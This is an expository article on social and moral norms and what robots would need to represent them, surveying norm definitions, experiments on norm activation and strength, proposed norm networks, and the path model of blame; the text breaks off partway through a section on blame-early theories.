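# Social and Moral Norms Shared by People and Robots

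## What is a norm, and what would a robot need in order to have one?

Social and moral norms are the shared rules by which members of a community guide their own conduct and judge one another's, such as waiting your turn, keeping quiet in a library and not taking what belongs to someone else. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have long studied these rules, and robots are a newer reason to study them. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) points out that robots are entering health care, education and security, where people will expect them to follow the local norms. Whether a robot can follow a norm in the same sense as a person depends on what a norm is.

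Eight people stand in line at a coffee shop. Most of them take milk in their coffee, a few come at the same time every day, and all of them wait their turn. Only the waiting is a norm. A customer who walks past the line to the counter wrongs the other seven, and they will think so even if they keep quiet. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) uses the examples of taking milk and waiting in line to separate norms from preferences. Many people take milk, but they don't demand it of each other, so it is only a widespread preference. Coming at the same time every day is a habit, which a regular would keep even after learning that nobody else comes at that hour.

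Values also differ from norms, because a value is an ideal that many different actions can serve across many situations, while a norm tells people what to do in one kind of situation. Fairness is a value, and the queue is one way to honour it, but the shop could honour it just as well by handing out numbered tickets.

### The working definition

Malle, Bello and Scheutz define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context. The instruction counts as a norm only if enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it. A norm's *prevalence* is the share of people who follow it, and its *normative demand* is how strongly people require it of each other. "Action" includes mental acts, omissions and bringing about an outcome.

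Prevalence and demand usually rise and fall together, but they are distinct. When a community's norms are changing, people may keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. A norm that is only modestly demanded may still be very prevalent because people benefit from complying with it. Demand also comes in degrees, and English has words for them, from "suggest" to "require" and from "frown on" to "forbid."

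One objection to the condition that people actually follow the instruction comes from the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts his report that they hunted alone and avoided accepting gifts so that nobody could expect them to share. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, yet that norm explains why they avoided these situations. The definition can probably accommodate the Ik if prevalence means compliance among people who are in the context where the norm applies, since the Ik deliberately stayed out of that context. But then the frequency of a behaviour doesn't directly show how prevalent a norm is, which is a problem for a robot that learns by watching.

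The definition does not mention punishment, although many social scientists have made it central to theirs. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish those who do not. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out because a community could conceivably uphold a norm without ever having to punish anyone. That argument rests only on what is conceivable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives stronger ones. Anthropologists have found social norms that involve no sanctions. People often go on conforming when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. Punishing is also a burden on the punisher, so a theory that rests compliance on punishment has to explain why anyone punishes. Adding a further norm that requires punishment does not solve this, because the theory must then explain why people follow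 that norm. Finally, fear of a penalty is not distinctive of norms. Someone who keeps a swimsuit on at a public beach purely to avoid a fine would do so whatever the other bathers did or thought. Sanctions still matter as evidence of a norm, since people who demand something of each other often criticise or punish those who refuse it.

### Bicchieri's account

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a person prefers to follow a social norm on two conditions: she expects others to follow it (an *empirical expectation*), and she believes others think people ought to follow it (a *normative expectation*). The customer in the coffee shop waits because she expects the others to wait and expects them to think that she should. If she found everyone crowding the counter, she might no longer prefer to wait, even though her character and her opinion of queues had not changed.

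The two accounts have nearly the same ingredients, but prevalence and demand are facts about a community, while Bicchieri's expectations are one person's beliefs, which can be wrong. There is some evidence that beliefs about other people strongly influence what people do. The encyclopedia cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur, in which the main influence on whether people discriminated was what they believed society said they should do, rather than what they personally thought was right.

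Jon Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior*, however, classes the norm against breaking into a queue as unconditional, meaning that it has the form "do X" or "do not do Y". This is closer to the conditional view than it seems, because a rule such as "don't push in" can contain no condition while people's willingness to obey it still depends on what they expect others to do. This distinction matters in practice for a robot, because one that stores only the rule has no basis for acting differently once people stop queueing.

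### Types of norm

A norm can tell people what they should do (a prescription), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission). In the coffee shop, a customer should join the line at the back, must not push in, and may read her phone while she waits. A single prescription can guide someone's behavior because it specifies an action. A prohibition only rules an action out, and as Malle and colleagues noted in 2020, there is no end to the things that people must not do. Even a complete list of prohibitions for the coffee shop would not tell a robot how to buy a coffee there.

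People also divide norms into social and moral ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the usual distinction that moral norms deal with justice, well-being and rights, whereas conventional norms, such as those of traffic, rituals and games, are arbitrary and help people to coordinate. The queue is hard to classify this way because it coordinates eight people who want the same counter, and someone who jumps it also treats the others unfairly.

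Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, prefer to place moral and social-conventional norms on a continuum, with a typical case at each end. Moral norms, at one end, belong to a hierarchy that leads up to abstract principles and values. Social-conventional norms, at the other, can stand alone and regulate one particular behaviour, such as which side of the plate the fork goes on. In their view, norms across the whole range are alike in that people who treat an instruction as a norm take account of how many others follow it and demand that it be followed.

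That last claim is disputed. Many people think a moral norm is binding whatever other people do, and the Stanford entry mentions a conception of moral norms as internalised, unconditional imperatives. If that conception is right, the moral end of the continuum differs in kind, because a prohibition on cruelty would still hold however many people became cruel. *Norms* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook of moral psychology, still treats the division into conventional, social, moral and legal norms as a subject of debate. The continuum is attractive for engineers because one format could hold both "say good morning" and "do not hurt the patient", with a much higher demand attached to the second.

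### A norm in the community, in the agent and in the action

The 2019 definition distinguishes three claims about norms that are easily confused. A norm *exists* when enough people in a community follow an instruction and demand that others follow it. An agent *represents* the norm when it knows that they do. An agent *complies* with the norm when it tries to follow the instruction because it knows this.

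A robot can behave as a norm requires without having the norm. Suppose a delivery robot sent to fetch coffee stops behind the last person in line, moves forward when she does, and reaches the counter in its turn. Any customer would say that it queued. But the robot may have only a route to the counter and a routine that brakes a metre short of any obstacle, in which case it waited because people were in its way. If the line bends toward the wall and leaves the direct route open, the same robot will drive past everyone. The customers shared a norm that the robot neither represented nor complied with, and its waiting in line was no evidence that it did.

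A programmer could repair this fault with a rule: find the end of the line and join it. Ribino and Lodato, of Italy's National Research Council, describe robots of roughly this sort, which revise a plan by adding or deleting actions as explicit social norms prescribe. Such a robot does hold an instruction that an engineer can inspect. Read strictly, though, the 2019 definition makes an instruction only part of a norm representation, because the agent must also know that people follow it and demand it. If the shop switches to numbered tickets, a robot with only the rule will keep lining up behind customers who are just standing about. It would have reason to stop if it also kept an estimate of how many people queue and how much they mind when someone doesn't.

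The ticket case also gives a workable meaning to complying "because" of a norm, which would otherwise seem to require a theory of robot motives. If the robot would change its behavior in the right way when the community's practices and demands changed, then it acts because of the norm, at least in a functional sense. It is harder to say whether a person's compliance involves anything more, but an engineer can probably leave that question open.

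Training a robot on examples does not by itself give it norms. Malle and colleagues complained that most learning methods available in 2019 taught a system to act in line with what people do or punish, without giving it any representation of a norm. Such a system can report only that an action came out as best. That action might reflect a norm, but it might equally reflect a desire, a habit or a convenient way of moving (people walk upright, though no norm requires it). The system also cannot recognise that two norms conflict, since it has no norms to compare. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) had similarly argued that competent moral action requires decision making, and that imitating norm-conforming behaviour is not enough.

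Newer tests are designed to rule out some of the ways an agent can conform to a norm without representing it. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for agents that see a scene in the first person and act in it, leaves the relevant norm out of the instructions and ensures that the agent can reach its goal whether it respects the norm or violates it. Respecting the norm requires the agent to change what it does, so compliance cannot be a by-product of completing the task, as it was for the coffee robot. An agent could still pass by recalling a familiar convention. *NormGym* (2026) prevents this by placing a newcomer in a community with a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm, which the newcomer has to infer from its interactions with the others. Success there is better evidence that an agent represents the norm than any amount of polite behaviour in a familiar setting, though it is still evidence from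 behaviour.

### Where the research programme came from

Much of this vocabulary comes from a collaboration between Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. In an interview with Brown University (2014), the Brown side said they would first study how moral competence works in people, then work out with computer scientists how to implement the same mechanisms in a machine, and finally test whether people trust a prototype's judgements and find its explanations convincing. One proposed test was whether people would leave a loved one in its care.

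Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, claimed that any robot which collaborates with, looks after or helps people must have moral competence, and divided that competence into four components. A year later they separated norms from the language for talking about them, which made five:

1. a system of norms;
2. a moral vocabulary, with terms for norms, for violations and for responses such as blaming and forgiving;
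3. moral cognition and affect, which cover noticing a violation, evaluating it and reacting to it;
4. moral decision making and action;
5. moral communication, such as criticising someone, offering a justification or apologising.

Malle and Scheutz later regrouped the parts of moral competence in *Learning How to Behave*, calling norms and vocabulary its constituents and judgement, action and communication its activities. This changes little of substance, but it makes clear that a robot cannot judge, act or apologise in the light of norms it does not have.

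Malle and Scheutz distinguished moral competence from moral agency, which other writers tie to consciousness, free will or even a soul. A robot might be only partly competent, able to judge other people's violations well but unable to plan around norms itself, as young children often are. They also predicted that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they perceive it to have a system of norms and at least one of the other four elements. In 2015 they thought that a basic mastery of norms was within reach of the AI of the day if designers kept to a manageable set of contexts, such as home care for the elderly. Ten years later, Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, still found social and moral competence missing from artificial agents, citing a voice assistant that does not know why it should not announce the weather to someone who is asleep. The example is an illustration rather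 than a test result, but it shows the kind of mistake that the programme was meant to prevent.

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil presented the chapter *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* at a robot ethics conference in 2015, and it appeared in print in 2017. Its main claim is that robots which serve as collaborators and social partners need a *norm capacity*, the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. To explain what that involves, the chapter ascribes four properties to the human norm system.

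- *Flexible learning despite a general logical format.* People pick up norms of every kind, about queues or funerals or other people's property, although all of these share one general form.
- *Structured representations.* People do not keep norms as a loose list. Not eating with one's fingers is connected to being polite, and being polite to respect.
- *Context-sensitive activation.* The norm about waiting comes to mind at the counter and stays out of the way at the table.
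- *Continuous updating.* A traveller in a foreign country revises her norms as she finds out what the locals do and expect.

These are theoretical proposals. Malle and Scheutz conceded in 2015 that the empirical literature offered little guidance on how the human mind represents its network of norms, and most of the experiments on storage and activation came later. The chapter also defines a norm a little differently from the 2019 paper, by what an agent believes about its community, so an agent can hold an "illusory" norm that nobody else follows or expects. The threshold for "enough people" is not fixed. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* puts it at a majority in the typical case but lets it vary between communities and types of norm.

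Scheutz has since questioned how much of a norm can be stored in a robot. Arnold and Scheutz (2022) suggest in *Extended Norms* that a norm may be incompletely specified until those involved negotiate it, so that an agent can come to represent some principles only through its own actions and interactions. For example, when a second till opens in a coffee shop, there is briefly no fact about who is next, and the customers settle it with a glance or a question. A robot with a perfect record of the shop's norms would not find the answer there and would have to ask.

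## How do people store norms and call them up in a situation?

Most people lower their voices in a library without thinking about it. One explanation is that memory links the place to the behaviour, so the place automatically brings the norm to mind. Psychologists call this *norm activation*. *The Silence of the Library* (Aarts and Dijksterhuis, 2003) tested this idea on students in the Netherlands. Fifty of them looked at a photograph for 30 seconds. Some saw a library that they expected to visit after the experiment, some saw the same library without expecting a visit, and the rest saw an empty railway platform that they expected to visit. They then judged as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in an average of 524 milliseconds, compared with 568 for those who had only looked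 at the library and 578 for those who had seen the platform. The groups did not reliably differ on unrelated words.

The same set-up also changed behaviour. When 69 other students read words into a microphone, those who expected to visit the library spoke between 1.3 and 1.5 decibels more softly than the other two groups. In a third experiment, about 40 students ate a crumbly biscuit. Those who expected to visit an exclusive restaurant brushed crumbs off the table 1.79 times on average, against 0.60 for those who expected to visit a railway station. A month earlier, Aarts and Dijksterhuis had timed how fast each student agreed that words such as "well-mannered" described the right way to behave in that restaurant. Among students who later expected to visit it, those who had agreed faster tended to clean up more (a correlation of −.65 between response time and cleaning). How often they had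 recently been to such a restaurant made no difference. This is another difference between norms and habits, which need practice.

The library picture had no effect on students who did not expect to go there. This suggests that a place calls up its norms mainly for people who are about to act in it, which makes sense because somebody just walking past a library has no reason to whisper. The evidence is thin, though, because the groups were small and the main results all only narrowly reached statistical significance. Psychologists have also since failed to reproduce the results of several well-known experiments in which a brief cue changed people's behaviour.

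Field studies of littering give firmer evidence that a norm affects what people do only when it is on their minds. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished what most people do (a *descriptive* norm) from what most people approve of (an *injunctive* norm), which correspond roughly to prevalence and demand. They predicted that people would follow whichever of the two they were attending to. In a hospital car park they put handbills on windscreens, and as drivers walked to their cars, an assistant either walked past them or dropped a handbill in front of them. When the car park was littered, seeing the handbill dropped raised the share of drivers who littered from 32% to 54%. When it was clean, seeing this lowered the share from 14% to 6%. Drivers who were just copying the assistant would have littered more in both cases. Neither change was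 statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was.

Cialdini and colleagues got a clearer result in a dormitory, where 484 residents found fliers in their mailboxes. When the floor was spotless, 10.7% dropped the flier. When it was spotless except for a piece of watermelon rind, only 3.6% did, and when it was covered in rubbish, 26.7% did. A windy day in the car park prompted the next study. The litter blew against a wall and looked as if somebody had swept it up, and almost nobody littered. The researchers then swept the litter into piles themselves. After seeing the assistant drop a handbill, 18% of drivers littered near the piles, compared with 45% where the same litter lay scattered.

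Nearly all of these people presumably already knew that they should not litter, so the rind and the piles must have changed how much that knowledge influenced them at the time. It is less clear which norm each cue brought to mind, because the researchers could not check what anyone was attending to. They conceded that a lone piece of rind might remind people of disapproval of littering as well as of what others do.

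### What comes to mind in a scene

Each of these experiments examined a norm that the researchers had picked in advance. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) instead let people produce the norms themselves. They used photographs of eight public scenes: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. Each of 119 US online workers saw four of them. A sentence first gave the participant a role, such as farm worker, because a waiter and a customer follow different norms in the same restaurant. The participant then had a minute to type as many answers as possible to one question, the same for all four scenes. A third of the participants answered "What are you supposed to do here?", a third "What are you allowed to do here?" and a third "What are you not allowed to do here?" Two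 coders grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk".

People listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions or permissions, with averages of 4.95, 6.37 and 7.03 per scene. They also agreed less on prohibitions than on prescriptions. Among the ten most common answers to each question about a scene, each prescription came from an average of 37% of the people who answered that question, and each prohibition from 27%.

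The largest difference was in context specificity. Malle and colleagues counted how many of a scene's top ten norms appeared in no other scene's top ten. They found that 87.5% of prescriptions were unique (they had reported a preliminary figure of 95% in 2019), as were 82.5% of permissions but only 48.8% of prohibitions. These percentages depend a good deal on the choice of scenes, which included places as different as a cave and a boardroom. Eight restaurants would presumably share many more norms. The measure also ignores everything below tenth place, so a norm that ranked third for the library and eleventh for the boardroom would count as unique to the library.

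Prohibitions did not come to mind more easily than prescriptions, although psychologists often find that bad things affect people more strongly than good ones. The wording may have been responsible, because "not allowed" is a negated phrase and negations take longer to process. A second study, with 120 people for each type of norm, therefore used the word "forbidden" instead, and the same differences appeared. The researchers also asked people what came to mind when they saw each scene. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched a common association, so people in the norm task were not just naming whatever the picture suggested.

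Half of the top five prescriptions did not appear among the permissions for the same scene, even though people may do anything they should do there. When asked what is allowed, people apparently don't start by going through what is required.

### Recognising a norm

Producing a norm is harder than recognising one, and prohibitions might just be difficult to put into words. In their second experiment, Malle and colleagues removed this difficulty by supplying the actions. They analysed data from 322 online workers, who each saw four scenes. Each scene came with fourteen actions, shown one at a time, and participants pressed a key to answer yes or no to a question such as "Should you do this here?" or "Are you forbidden to do this here?" Seven of the actions were ones that people in the first experiment had often listed for that scene, and the other seven came from the lists for other scenes.

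If a picture of a scene has already brought that scene's norms to mind, people should accept those norms faster than norms taken from other scenes. They did so for prescriptions and permissions but not for prohibitions.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes to the scene's own norms | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Said yes to borrowed norms | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say yes to the scene's own norms | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
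| Time to say yes to borrowed norms | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |

Malle and colleagues also calculated how well people told the two kinds of action apart. Acceptance rates alone are a poor guide to this, because a participant who says yes to everything will accept all of a scene's own norms. The researchers therefore used a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the two rates:

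d′ = z(share of own norms accepted) − z(share of borrowed norms accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who accepts a scene's own norms and borrowed norms equally often scores 0, and someone who accepts 69% of the scene's own norms and 31% of the borrowed ones scores about 1. The average score was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions.

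Malle and colleagues base their explanation on the point that only prescriptions tell people what to do. A customer benefits from recalling a restaurant's prescriptions as soon as she enters, but recalling every prohibition too would be wasteful, since most of the forbidden actions would never occur to her. A prohibition becomes useful when she considers the action it forbids, and on this account that is when she retrieves it. In their example, some beaches permit nudity, so others need a rule against it, but no beach needs a special rule against murder because none permits it. In the experiment, people would have had to look up each prohibition as they read the action, whether or not it belonged to the scene, so the scene's own prohibitions had no advantage.

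The times for "no" answers fit this explanation. People took 1,443 milliseconds on average to deny that they should do something and 1,779 to deny that it was forbidden. They took 1,715 milliseconds to deny that an action was allowed, although they had been quick to accept permissions. Denying that an action is allowed amounts to calling it prohibited, so this delay is expected if people are generally slow to think about prohibitions.

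The d′ scores are weaker support. Malle and colleagues take the low score for prohibitions to mean that people have real trouble telling a scene's own prohibitions from borrowed ones. But the calculation treats every yes to a borrowed norm as an error, though such a norm often applies to the scene too. Suppose a prohibition on shouting comes from the library list and the picture shows a boardroom. A participant who says that shouting is forbidden there is right, but her answer lowers her score. This could have happened often, since about half of the top prohibitions in the first experiment were common to several scenes. If the borrowed prohibitions were rules that hold almost everywhere, that might also help explain why people accepted them faster than a scene's own, a reversal the researchers could not readily explain. In a replication with new scenes, still under way when they wrote, people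 were equally slow to accept both kinds, so it is safer to conclude only that a scene's own prohibitions have no speed advantage.

The eight scenes also contained little danger. A building site or a chemistry laboratory might bring prohibitions to mind immediately, and Malle and colleagues accept that people could think of more prohibitions for risky places and agree on them more.

### How strong a norm is

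Talking on the phone in a train and pushing another passenger to the ground both break prohibitions, but people consider the second more serious. Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, traditionally has one operator for each type of norm, so it can't represent this difference. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle asked whether people share a scale of norm strength. He studied the words someone might use to teach a norm to a newcomer. Agreement on the order of phrases such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden" would suggest that they are more than loose synonyms.

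In the first of four studies, 120 online workers each ranked 23 terms, either from most to least strongly prescribed or from most to least strongly prohibited. Malle measured agreement by correlating each person's ranking with the group's. The average correlation was .60 for prescriptions and .76 for prohibitions. A few people had negative correlations, perhaps because they ranked the terms in reverse. Excluding them raised the averages to .69 and .88. In other studies, where people judged how good or bad various actions were, the corresponding correlations were about .7.

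The second study replaced ranking with ratings from 1 to 10 and split the terms into two sets. Some terms appeared in both sets, alongside different terms in each, and received almost identical scores. The average ratings correlated at .98 with the earlier ranks. In the third study, participants imagined joining a new community and judged how strongly its members wanted something when they called it "required" or "forbidden". Agreement was lower this time, at .57 for prescriptions and .68 for prohibitions. Even permissions differed slightly, with "permitted" leaning towards encouragement and "tolerated" towards discouragement.

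For the fourth study, 190 people both ranked and rated a short list of terms, with average correlations between .74 and .83. Malle kept the terms whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap on either task, which left five levels on each side. These are the mean ratings, on a scale from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"):

| Prescriptions | Strength | Prohibitions | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
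| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

This is good evidence that English speakers share an ordering. The number five is less meaningful than it seems, because a larger sample would have narrowed the confidence intervals and could probably have separated more terms. Malle also leaves open whether the steps are equal, meaning that "called for" exceeds "encouraged" by as much as "encouraged" exceeds "suggested".

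Malle argues that the scale belongs to norms and not just to vocabulary, since several different sets of words produced the same four or five levels. The levels therefore do not depend on particular words, but the participants were still judging words, not actual norms. We can only infer that someone who remembers the library's rule about silence has also stored how strong it is. She might work out the strength when she needs it, for instance by imagining how people would react if she shouted.

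### Do norms form a network?

In 2019 Malle and colleagues refined the idea that people organize norms in memory rather than keep them as a loose list. They proposed a network in which each link represents the probability that two norms become active in the same context. They expected the network to have a core of important or widely shared norms surrounded by weaker ones. They also expected it to have "small-world" properties, as networks of word meanings do. Norms would form tight clusters, one for each kind of context, and a few connecting norms would keep the paths between clusters short.

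The 2021 experiments provide little support for this. If people reach the core of a network first, they should mention the most widely shared norms earliest. They did tend to, but the correlation was only −.26, so agreement accounted for about 7% of the variation in order. The same pattern would appear if people stored norms as a list, with no links between them, and recalled the strongest first. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that they have no other direct evidence about how norms are organised.

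The recognition task also suggests that the clusters overlap. In the first experiment, prescriptions seemed to belong almost entirely to one scene each, but people in the second accepted 51% of the prescriptions from other scenes. Many norms evidently apply in places where people don't think to mention them. The true overlap is probably smaller than 51%, because the researchers left out actions that would have been absurd in another scene, such as checking out books in a public bathroom. Some overlap is compatible with a network, which needs norms that connect its clusters, but it counts against the idea that each context has a set of norms it shares with no other.

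An older experiment tested the links between norms more directly. When one idea in a memory network becomes active, the activation should spread to its neighbours and weaken with distance. Cialdini and colleagues had students rate how closely various norms were related to the norm against littering, then left handbills with reminders of different norms on cars outside a public library. Drivers threw 10% of the handbills on the ground when the message was not to litter, 15% when it was to recycle, 18% when it was to turn off unnecessary lights and 22% when it was to vote. The figure was 25% for a message about visiting an art museum, which contained no norm. The trend was significant, but the only individual messages that differed reliably were those about littering and the art museum.

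Those results show that reminding people of one norm can affect their compliance with another, but not that the norms themselves are connected. Recycling and littering both involve rubbish, so an association between the two ideas would be enough to explain the effect. Malle and colleagues point out that such associations would be a bad basis for storing norms. Tables and chairs, for example, are closely associated in memory, but people should eat at tables and sit on chairs.

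*Beyond the single norm* (2023) is a more recent attempt to map a network, in this case of opinions about energy and the environment in the north-eastern United States. It had 3,872 participants in three studies. In the first study, 1,000 residents estimated how many people in the region held each of 50 views, for example that offshore wind is a good source of energy. Estimates for views on similar subjects tended to go together. In the last study, some of the 2,474 participants learned the true figure for one view, such as that 85% of residents thought well of offshore wind. This also changed their estimates for related views, and the change was larger when the views had been closely correlated in the first study. Even for strongly correlated views, the change was modest, at about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. There were signs of a smaller effect on views that were only indirectly connected.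 Broad views did not influence narrow ones more than narrow views influenced broad ones, which is some evidence against a hierarchy with general principles at the top.

The experimental part of *Beyond the single norm* is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns a different kind of network from the one proposed in 2019. Most of the 50 items are opinions, such as that nuclear power plants are risky, rather than instructions to act. A link in this network means that two views seem similarly common, whereas in the 2019 proposal it means that two norms come to mind together. Someone who learns that most of her neighbours favour wind power can infer that they probably favour renewable energy in general, without a stored link between the two.

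Norms that reliably come to mind together might not be linked to each other. In 2019, Malle and colleagues described an alternative in which particular features of a scene each activate their own norms. Bookshelves might call up silence and a loan desk might call up returning books on time, so the two norms would appear together because libraries have both features. Researchers could test between the two accounts by reminding people of one library norm without showing them a library, then timing how fast they recognise another. The reminder should speed up recognition if the norms are linked, but make little difference if each depends on its own feature of the scene.

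All of these experiments took place in the United States or the Netherlands, and the work on norm strength included only English words. What people must do in a restaurant varies by country, but eight photographs and a sample of US online workers cannot show whether people everywhere are slower to think of what they must not do.

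## How do people decide whom to blame for breaking a norm?

A nurse gives a patient ten milligrams of morphine instead of the five listed on the chart. The patient's daughter finds out and tells the nurse she should have checked. The daughter has identified a norm the nurse broke, held her to it and obliged her to answer.

In the paradigm case of blame in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), one person wrongs another, who responds with resentment and a rebuke. People can also blame someone silently, or for a bad attitude. *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) nevertheless treats "communicative blame" as the basic form, and argues that its purpose is to bring people into closer alignment. Malle and Scheutz call blame pedagogical because it gives the violator reasons not to break the norm again. They infer that blame could regulate a robot only if the robot took it into account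 in its next choice.

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish privately judging that someone deserves blame from publicly blaming her. They also distinguish blame from anger. The daughter could be angry about the illness or the weather, or angry with the nurse without knowing why. But if she says the nurse deserves blame, other people will expect her to say what for.

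### Permissibility, wrongness, blame and punishment

The daughter might judge that nurses may not exceed the prescribed dose (permissibility), that this nurse was wrong to exceed it (wrongness), that the nurse deserves a lot of blame, or that the hospital should suspend her (punishment). The first two judgements are about the action, and the last two are about the person who did it.

Experiments often treat these judgements as interchangeable. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested whether they are. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Different versions changed whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the welding would burn it, and whether it did. Four groups of 160 online volunteers each answered one question about eight such stories. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average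 ratings each factor explained.

| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

In Cushman's experiments, the harm an agent actually caused made little difference to judgments of wrongness and permissibility but a considerable difference to blame and punishment. Legal punishment can also depend on harm. Cushman notes that in Massachusetts, a drunk driver who hit a tree could expect a $250 fine, while one who killed a child faced at least two and a half years in prison, even if the two had driven equally badly. The review *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) still cites these experiments as evidence that people judge wrongness mainly by what the agent believed and wanted.

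The figures for wrongness and permissibility are so similar that the experiment gives no reason to treat them as separate judgements. The main difference is that people can ask whether an action is permissible before anyone has done it. It is unclear whether people call a justified violation wrong. Someone who kills in self-defence may deserve no blame, but Malle and colleagues suggest that observers might still feel that killing was the wrong type of action.

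### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues call their account the *path model* because people's reasoning takes one of two paths, depending on whether they think the agent acted intentionally.

Blame starts when someone detects that an event has broken a norm. If the daughter notices only that her mother is unusually drowsy, she has nothing to blame anyone for until she sees from the chart that a norm was broken. Detecting a violation requires a system of norms but not much emotion. People with psychopathy can recognise violations even though other people's distress does not move them.

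The daughter then looks for an agent who caused the event. If a fault in the infusion pump doubled the dose and nobody could be connected with the fault, she may be upset but has nobody to blame. The agent must also be able to understand norms and control their own behaviour, which is why people blame infants and the severely mentally ill little or not at all.

If the nurse did cause the overdose, the daughter asks whether the nurse meant to. People often judge this from small clues. Malle and Scheutz report that about 75% of people thought a woman who took a T-shirt out of a shop without paying did so intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt supports that judgment, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room suggests an accident.

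Suppose the nurse doubled the dose on purpose. The daughter now considers the nurse's reasons, which affect how much blame she deserves even when the dose and the harm are the same. If the patient was in agony and no doctor was answering the phone, the nurse deserves less blame, though perhaps still some, because justification comes in degrees. If the nurse wanted a quiet shift, she deserves about as much blame as anyone could for that act.

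If the overdose was an accident, the daughter asks instead whether the nurse should have prevented it and whether she could have. A nurse has an obligation to give her own patient the right dose. If the chart was legible and she skipped the usual check, she could have prevented the error and deserves considerable blame. If the pharmacy mislabeled the vial and no check would have revealed it, she deserves little or none, and the daughter will probably turn her attention to the pharmacist. Capacity depends on physical ability as well as knowledge, since a nurse might notice the error but be unable to stop the pump in time.

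People can therefore blame someone more for an accident than for a deliberate act. They may blame the nurse who skipped the check more than the one who knowingly exceeded the dose to relieve someone's agony.

People do not always go through these steps one at a time. Someone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday learns at once that it was unintentional and that he had an obligation to remember. The order matters mainly when information is missing, so Guglielmo and Malle tested it by giving participants brief, incomplete descriptions of norm violations and letting them ask anything they liked to decide who or what was to blame. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked about its cause. Those who knew that a person had caused it mostly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew that it was intentional mostly asked about reasons. The pattern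 was less clear for unintentional events, because people asked whether the event could have been prevented but also about background details and the part other people had played. In another version, the researchers offered pieces of information, and participants were quickest to accept the kinds that the model predicts, even with only two seconds to decide.

A separate experiment by Monroe and Malle tested the split between the two paths. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident, and judged how much blame he deserved. They then learned either his reason for breaking it or whether he could have prevented it. They took longer to revise their judgement when they learned a reason, because they had to rethink whether it was an accident.

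These results are good evidence that intentionality determines what people want to know next. They are weaker evidence of how much blame each answer adds or removes, and Malle and colleagues concede that their model makes no quantitative predictions. Their own laboratory also ran the tests.

### Obligation depends on role

Most experiments on blame use stories in which the agent obviously had a duty to prevent the harm, so there is little direct evidence about how obligation affects blame. The available evidence suggests that it matters a great deal. Malle and colleagues cite research by Hamilton in which people higher in a hierarchy had stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and received more blame when they failed. In the hospital, a visitor who glanced at the pump and didn't notice the wrong number would receive no blame, and a student nurse might receive some. A ward manager who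 had left one nurse in charge of thirty patients might receive a good deal, even though the manager never touched the morphine.

Relationships create obligations too. People blame parents for what their small children do and dog owners for what their dogs do, because the parent or owner could and should have prevented it. But parents have no obligation to prevent their adult children's misconduct at work. Knowledge can also strengthen an obligation. For example, a nurse who knows that two drugs have nearly identical packaging has more reason to double-check.

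### Does the wish to blame come first?

On the path model, blame results from people's conclusions about causes and intentions. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call theories of this kind "blame-late" and contrast them with "blame-early" theories, on which blame influences those conclusions. The most developed blame-early theory is the *culpable control* model, which Alicke (2000) set out in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*. On this view, people immediately approve or disapprove of an event and those involved. Disapproval inclines them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. If the daughter already dislikes the nurse, she will be more likely to conclude that the nurse caused the overdose and could have avoided it.

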